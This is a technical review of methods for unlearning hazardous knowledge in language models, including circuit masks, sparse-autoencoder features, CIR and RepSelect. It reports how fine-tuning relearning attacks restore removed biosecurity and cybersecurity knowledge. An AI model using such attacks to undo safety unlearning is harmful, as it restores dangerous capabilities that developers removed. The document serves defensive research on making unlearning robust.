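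When the task was to forget WMDP's biosecurity material, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 31.5% with a global update, 28.4% with random components and 26.4% with the circuit. Accuracy on retained science questions was 46.7%, 44.1% and 45.7%. The researchers argue that such results create an "illusion of effectiveness", because factual circuits change so little that a circuit located earlier happens to remain useful. But for someone who wants to remove facts, that would be a reason to use the circuit. The evidence that it helps is weak, because both restricted edits brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the circuit retained only 1.6 points more accuracy on the science questions than random components did.

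The researchers also fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and used it to restrict a new run from the original weights. This worked considerably better than using the earlier circuit. But it requires the full run that the restriction is meant to replace, so it isn't a practical shortcut. It also may not work for unlearning, because the test taught the model a skill, and successful unlearning may leave no working circuit to find.

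Circuits seem to change less during unlearning when the parameters are located using gradients. On arithmetic, the circuit distance was 1.31 with WAGLE and 1.27 with a version of CLUE that estimates effects from gradients, compared with 1.55 for the version that learns a mask. This makes sense because gradients indicate how the weights are about to change. But the two versions of CLUE had nearly the same accuracy, so the smaller change in the circuit did not noticeably improve the model.

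### Revising the selection during a run

One response is to change which parameters can be edited during training. Qian and colleagues reconsider the selection only once, at step 160 of 200. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already adjusted masks throughout training in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, for models that receive one deletion request after another.

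Their procedure saves the model at that point and runs a 20-step trial in which the lowest-ranked 1% of the selected vectors are replaced with the best of those left out. If the trial does not raise $J$ by more than a preset threshold, the run continues with the original selection. Otherwise, the procedure returns to the saved model, completes the run five times, with 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the vectors replaced, and keeps the final model with the highest $J$.

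| Data and loss | Average gain in $J$ | Gain from always trying all five |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, NPO | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| TOFU, SimNPO | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| TOFU, gradient difference | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| LACUNA, NPO | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| LACUNA, SimNPO | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| LACUNA, gradient difference | 0.165 | 0.283 |
| The same with new seeds, without birth cities | 0.010 | 0.183 |

The largest gain, 0.165, is only 0.16% of a score of about 102. Half of the 12 runs behind it improved, and none could have got worse, because the unchanged selection is always one of the options and the procedure picks the winner by the same score that the researchers report. Choosing the best of several results produces a gain even when they differ only by luck. If the four replacements changed $J$ only at random, typically by 0.01 in either direction, keeping the best of the five models would raise $J$ by about 0.01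 on average, which is as large as most of the gains in the table. A control that replaced vectors at random would have shown how much of the gain was luck, but Qian and colleagues don't report one.

The procedure requires modest extra computation. The 20-step trial adds 10% to the length of a run, and completing all five versions brings the total to 1.8 times the original. Half of the runs went that far, so the average was 1.45 times. The researchers compare this with an exhaustive search at five points in training, which would take 16 times as much computation as one run. A closer comparison is with skipping the trial and always completing the five versions from step 160, which would take 1.8 times as much computation as a normal run and capture all of the gain available at that step. The procedure with the trial captured 29% to 58% of that gain in the main tests and 5% with the new seeds.

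The revision also addresses the problem of outdated rankings only indirectly. It takes its replacements from the order calculated before training, so it only swaps vectors near the bottom of the original selection for those that just missed it. A vector that started far down the list but became important by step 160 would still be left out. Recalculating the Intervention Score from the partly trained model would require little more than a new set of gradients. Comparing the new ranking with the old one and with random replacements, and scoring the final models on questions not used to choose them, would show whether the best weights to edit change during unlearning.

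## Is it better to choose directions than layers or neurons?

Every method so far chooses layers, value vectors or single weights to edit. This works best when each of them has one function, but most neurons seem to have many. Interpretability researchers think a model represents far more features than it has neurons, where a feature is anything the model keeps track of, such as "this text is about viruses". It can do this by representing each feature as its own direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, with directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Only a few features are active in any one text, so the overlaps usually cause little interference.

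In such a model, editing a neuron affects every feature that uses it. A more precise edit would change only the component along the direction for viruses and leave alone the other features that use the same neurons.

### What it costs to remove a direction

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The feature to forget has the direction $f=(0.8, 0.6)$ and the feature to keep has the direction $r=(-0.6, 0.8)$, so both features use both neurons. We can measure how much of a feature remains after an edit by taking the dot product of its edited vector with its original direction. This dot product is 1 before the edit.

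Switching off the first neuron turns $f$ into $(0, 0.6)$ and $r$ into $(0, 0.8)$. The dot products fall to 0.36 and 0.64, so the edit removes 64% of the forget feature and 36% of the retain feature. Removing the direction $f$ from every activation $x$ works much better:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot f)\,f.$$

This removes all of the forget feature and none of the retain feature, because the two directions are perpendicular.

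But two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, and superposition means that there are more features than that. Suppose instead that the retain feature is $r=(0,1)$. Now $f\cdot r=0.6$, and removing $f$ turns $r$ into

$$(0,1) - 0.6\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.48, 0.64).$$

After the edit removes $f$, what remains of $r$ has a dot product of 0.64 with the original $r$, so the edit removes 36% of the feature we wanted to keep. In general, the fraction lost is $(f\cdot r)^2$, the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and $r$.

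We could protect $r$ by removing only the part of $f$ that is perpendicular to $r$. That part points along $(1,0)$, which here is the first neuron. This leaves the retain feature unharmed, but 36% of the forget feature remains. Choosing directions avoids the damage caused by shared neurons, but there is still a trade-off between forgetting and retaining when the directions overlap.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) compares similar options in real models by steering their activations as they run. One forget direction kept the part it shared with retained text, and the other was perpendicular to the average retained text. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, steering along the first direction reduced fluency at lower strengths than steering along the second.

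### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

To use directions, researchers first have to find them, and a common tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

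Each entry of $a$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives its direction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert\hat h - h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second adds up the feature strengths, which discourages the network from using many features at once. Nobody tells it which features to find. Researchers label them afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one.

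Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test of this tool for unlearning in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. In Gemma-2B, a small model with 18 layers, they found a feature at layer 9 that responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. They then asked the model a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero whenever it was active, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. When they set it to about −20 instead, the model gave one wrong answer a probability above 99%. A model that had lost the knowledge should have been unsure, so the intervention seems to have changed the answer without removing the knowledge.

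To cover more questions, Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were active too often on ordinary text, then picked those active most often on the biology forget set. In the newer Gemma-2-2B, this lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU did. It hurt accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less.

They also ran a control in which they kept the biology features as triggers but, when one became active, pushed the activations along a randomly chosen feature's direction. In Gemma-2-2B this worked much worse than using the right directions. In Gemma-2B it worked just as well, so in that model the autoencoder was useful for detecting biology, but its biology directions didn't matter. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses features in image generators only to detect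 concepts. It then replaces the affected patches with others from the same image, which keeps the activations within their normal range.

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

### SSPU: from features to a weight update

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* introduced SSPU, which uses the features to guide a permanent change. It computes each feature's average squared activation on the forget set, $F_j$, and on the retain set, $R_j$, and then the ratio

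$$\rho_j = \frac{F_j}{\max(R_j,\varepsilon)}.$$

Among the features with a high enough ratio, it selects those with the largest $F_j$, whose directions span a "relevant" subspace. The directions of the features with the smallest $F_j$ span an "irrelevant" subspace. For WMDP's cybersecurity topic, the relevant features included cyber threats and encryption, and the irrelevant ones included profits and the name "Jones".

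SSPU then modifies RMU in two ways. It projects RMU's random vector $u$ onto the irrelevant subspace. If the columns of $U_\perp$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push, the target is

$$c = \gamma\,\frac{U_\perp U_\perp^\top u}{\lVert U_\perp U_\perp^\top u\rVert}.$$

SSPU also penalises the part of each weight change $\delta$ that lies outside the relevant subspace, whose basis is $U_{\text{reg}}$:

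$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum \lVert (I - U_{\text{reg}}U_{\text{reg}}^\top)\,\delta\rVert^2.$$

Neither restriction is absolute. The penalty discourages changes outside the subspace but allows them. The procedure calculates the two subspaces separately, so they need not be perpendicular, and activations in the "irrelevant" one can still have a component in the relevant one.

These are the results for Gemma-2-2B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

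| Method | Cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| Steering one feature (weaker setting) | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

All the methods that changed weights edited the same matrices in layers 1 to 3, so the choice of layers can't explain the differences between them. But SSPU's lead over RMU on forgetting is only 3.2 points, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so RMU had left little to remove. The experiments don't test SSPU's two changes separately or replace its chosen features with random ones. They also don't include a global update or a relearning test.

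On rewritten questions, such as ones that put the request inside a story, accuracy stayed at or below 25% with SSPU but rose to between 33% and 42% with run-time steering.

SSPU still needed a search over layers. The researchers tried six layers and took the features from layer 3, where steering lowered cybersecurity accuracy the most. The search measured forgetting but not damage to the model. In the table, steering one feature cut MMLU by 21 points and GSM8K to zero, so the large drop at layer 3 might partly reflect general damage. The search also used the same test questions that SSPU's final score depends on.

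*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also makes the change permanent, by training a LoRA adapter to keep selected features inactive on the target text while preserving the model's activations on harmless text from the same field. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% after RMU. Accuracy on school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1%, compared with 67.8% after RMU. This is encouraging because nearby knowledge is usually the hardest to protect. However, someone still has to choose the layers in advance. And because the autoencoder stays fixed while the model changes, training could deactivate the features by moving the information into directions that the autoencoder doesn't detect.

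### PISCES: editing part of a value vector

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) apply the autoencoder to the weights themselves in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so an autoencoder that can split the output into features can also split each value vector. Their method, PISCES, tries to remove a concept from a value vector while keeping the vector's other features.

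PISCES first looks for features that promote words related to the concept, such as "Greek" and "Athens" for Greek culture. A person checks the candidates, which typically takes under a minute. The method then measures how strongly each value vector expresses each chosen feature, and selects the vectors whose strength is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the highest. It replaces the feature's strength in those vectors with $-\mu$ times that highest strength (with the sign reversed where necessary) and rebuilds each vector from its features.

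PISCES finds features in all layers automatically, so it needs no search over layers. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried ten values of $\tau$ and ten of $\mu$ for each concept, or 100 combinations. The smallest $\mu$ was 4, so the edit erases the concept from a value vector and also adds a strong component in the opposite direction, much as Farrell and colleagues did at run time.

They tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, and also tried 100 settings for each competing method. One of these methods, ELM, trains an adapter to make the model's predictions about the concept resemble its predictions about something harmless. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

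| Model and method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
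| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed about equally until the relearning test, when the RMU model recovered almost everything and the PISCES model recovered to about two thirds of its original score. That is a real advantage for PISCES, though its model still regained most of the knowledge. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but it had also cut the model's MMLU score by more than 40%, and a badly damaged model may be slower to relearn anything.

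The comparison doesn't include a global update. It also doesn't include zeroing the same value vectors entirely, which would have shown whether splitting them into features was better than selecting whole neurons.

PISCES depends heavily on the autoencoder. It worked well for golf and baseball, where the autoencoder had features that clearly matched the concept, and poorly for uranium, where it didn't. Across the eleven concepts, a better match between features and concept correlated with lower accuracy on the concept after the edit (−0.72). If the only available feature represents sport in general, suppressing it to remove baseball will probably affect other sports too. MMLU scores after the edit also tended to be lower for concepts with more selected features (−0.64), which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to small reconstruction errors adding up. PISCES doesn't edit the attention layers,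 which may hold some of the knowledge.

### CIR: leaving out what facts have in common

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) instead look for directions that the forget set shares with other text and keep those out of the update. Their method doesn't require an autoencoder.

Their example is a small Llama model that has to forget "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by damaging the link between France and Paris, but it can also damage how the model processes the word "capital". The ordinary unlearning update they computed for this sentence affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the sentence about France.

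The structure of the update explains why. For one MLP matrix, it has the form

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t\,a_t^\top,$$

where $a_t$ is the activation entering the matrix at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. The sentences about Paris and Madrid produce very similar activations, so an update built from one also changes the output for the other.

Sondej and Yang first tried masks, using a third sentence, about Rome, to predict which parts of the update would be harmful. They measured the damage to the Madrid fact as a share of the intended effect on a reworded Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns of the matrix reduced this share from 33% to 5%. Masks on single weights missed much of the damage, because the individual weights involved differed from fact to fact while the rows and columns stayed much the same. This is only one example, but it suggests that methods such as WAGLE,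 which score each weight separately, may be too fine-grained.

Rows and columns still correspond to individual entries of a vector, and in superposition each entry serves several features. CIR therefore removes directions instead. It collects the activations on the forget set, finds their mean and the directions along which they vary most (the principal components), and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along these:

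$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i,$$

where $a'$ is the activation without its component along the mean, and $p_i$ is the $i$th principal component. CIR does the same to the gradients, then builds the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang settled on 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients, and found that anything from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biosecurity and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. After unlearning, they attacked the model by fine-tuning it for 100 epochs on other facts from the same field, and recorded its peak accuracy. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for the two baselines, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers pushes the model's internal states away from their original values on the forget set. CIR reduced biosecurity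 accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better baseline did. The ratio is so large because that baseline barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the baseline lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

Their search over layers is more informative, because it shows the effect of CIR with the loss held fixed. The figures are cybersecurity accuracy after the attack, so lower is better. Every run was allowed to raise the Wikipedia loss by up to 0.5%, and none trained on a retain set.

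| Layers | Circuit Breakers | Circuit Breakers with CIR | CIR with its own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| 6–12 | 57.2% | 43.7% | 37.4% |
| 12–18 | 57.3% | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| 18–24 | 56.5% | 52.9% | 48.2% |
| 24–30 | 57.0% | 51.4% | 41.0% |

Adding CIR improved Circuit Breakers at every depth, by 3.6 to 13.5 points. The best group of layers beat the worst by more than 9 points with CIR but by only about 2 without it, perhaps because Circuit Breakers alone removed so little at any depth. Choosing directions therefore didn't make the choice of layers irrelevant, and Sondej and Yang still had to search for good layers. They report only one figure for each combination, so the smaller differences may be noise.

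CIR assumes that common directions are irrelevant to what the model should forget. This assumption makes sense for a specific fact about a virus, but Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the harmful directions may themselves be common.

### A wider test of the same idea

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) extends the method to tendencies as well as knowledge. It shrinks the leading directions rather than removing them. It multiplies the component along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ measures the direction's prominence and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest such value among the directions being shrunk. A direction ten times as prominent as the least prominent one therefore keeps a tenth of its strength.

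The evaluation was also fairer. RepSelect and its five competitors, among them NPO, SimNPO and RMU, each got 30 tuning trials and the same limit on how much they could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. The tests covered three models and five datasets, including ones on sycophancy and animal abuse. After a fine-tuning attack on separate examples, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best competitor, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original.

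Sondej and colleagues also propose that ordinary unlearning is so easy to undo because it mostly damages general knowledge of biology, which an attacker can restore with any biology text. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 leading directions of the biosecurity forget set account for 36% of the variation in the retain set's activations. Among the directions they analysed, those 50 received 34% of the changes made by a fine-tuning attacker, between 33% and 41% of those made by older unlearning methods, and about 6% of those made by RepSelect. RepSelect's low figure follows from its design, so it is weaker evidence for the explanation than the fact that RepSelect's edits also lasted longer.

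### How many directions can an edit protect?

The most direct way to protect retained knowledge is to forbid any change along the directions it uses, as AlphaEdit does. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies the same restriction to LoRA updates. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) proves that it can work perfectly. If a weight change satisfies

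$$\Delta W\,x = 0$$

for every vector $x$ that a retained text feeds into each edited matrix, the first edited matrix gives the same output as before. The next one then receives the same input, and so on up to the model's answer, however large the change is.

The guarantee covers only texts whose vectors all lie in the protected directions, and protecting more directions leaves fewer for unlearning. If a matrix takes vectors with 4,096 entries and the retained texts use 4,000 independent directions, the update can act on only the remaining 96. If the forget set's vectors lie entirely within the 4,000 protected directions, no permitted update to that matrix can change how it responds to them. In practice, developers protect only the most prominent retained directions, which gives the update more directions to use but allows some damage to the model's performance on retained texts.

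Topics that overlap heavily, such as dangerous virology and vaccine research, are the hardest case because protecting the harmless one may leave almost nothing to edit. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether enough is left to edit for unlearning when the protected text comes from the same field as the text to be forgotten.
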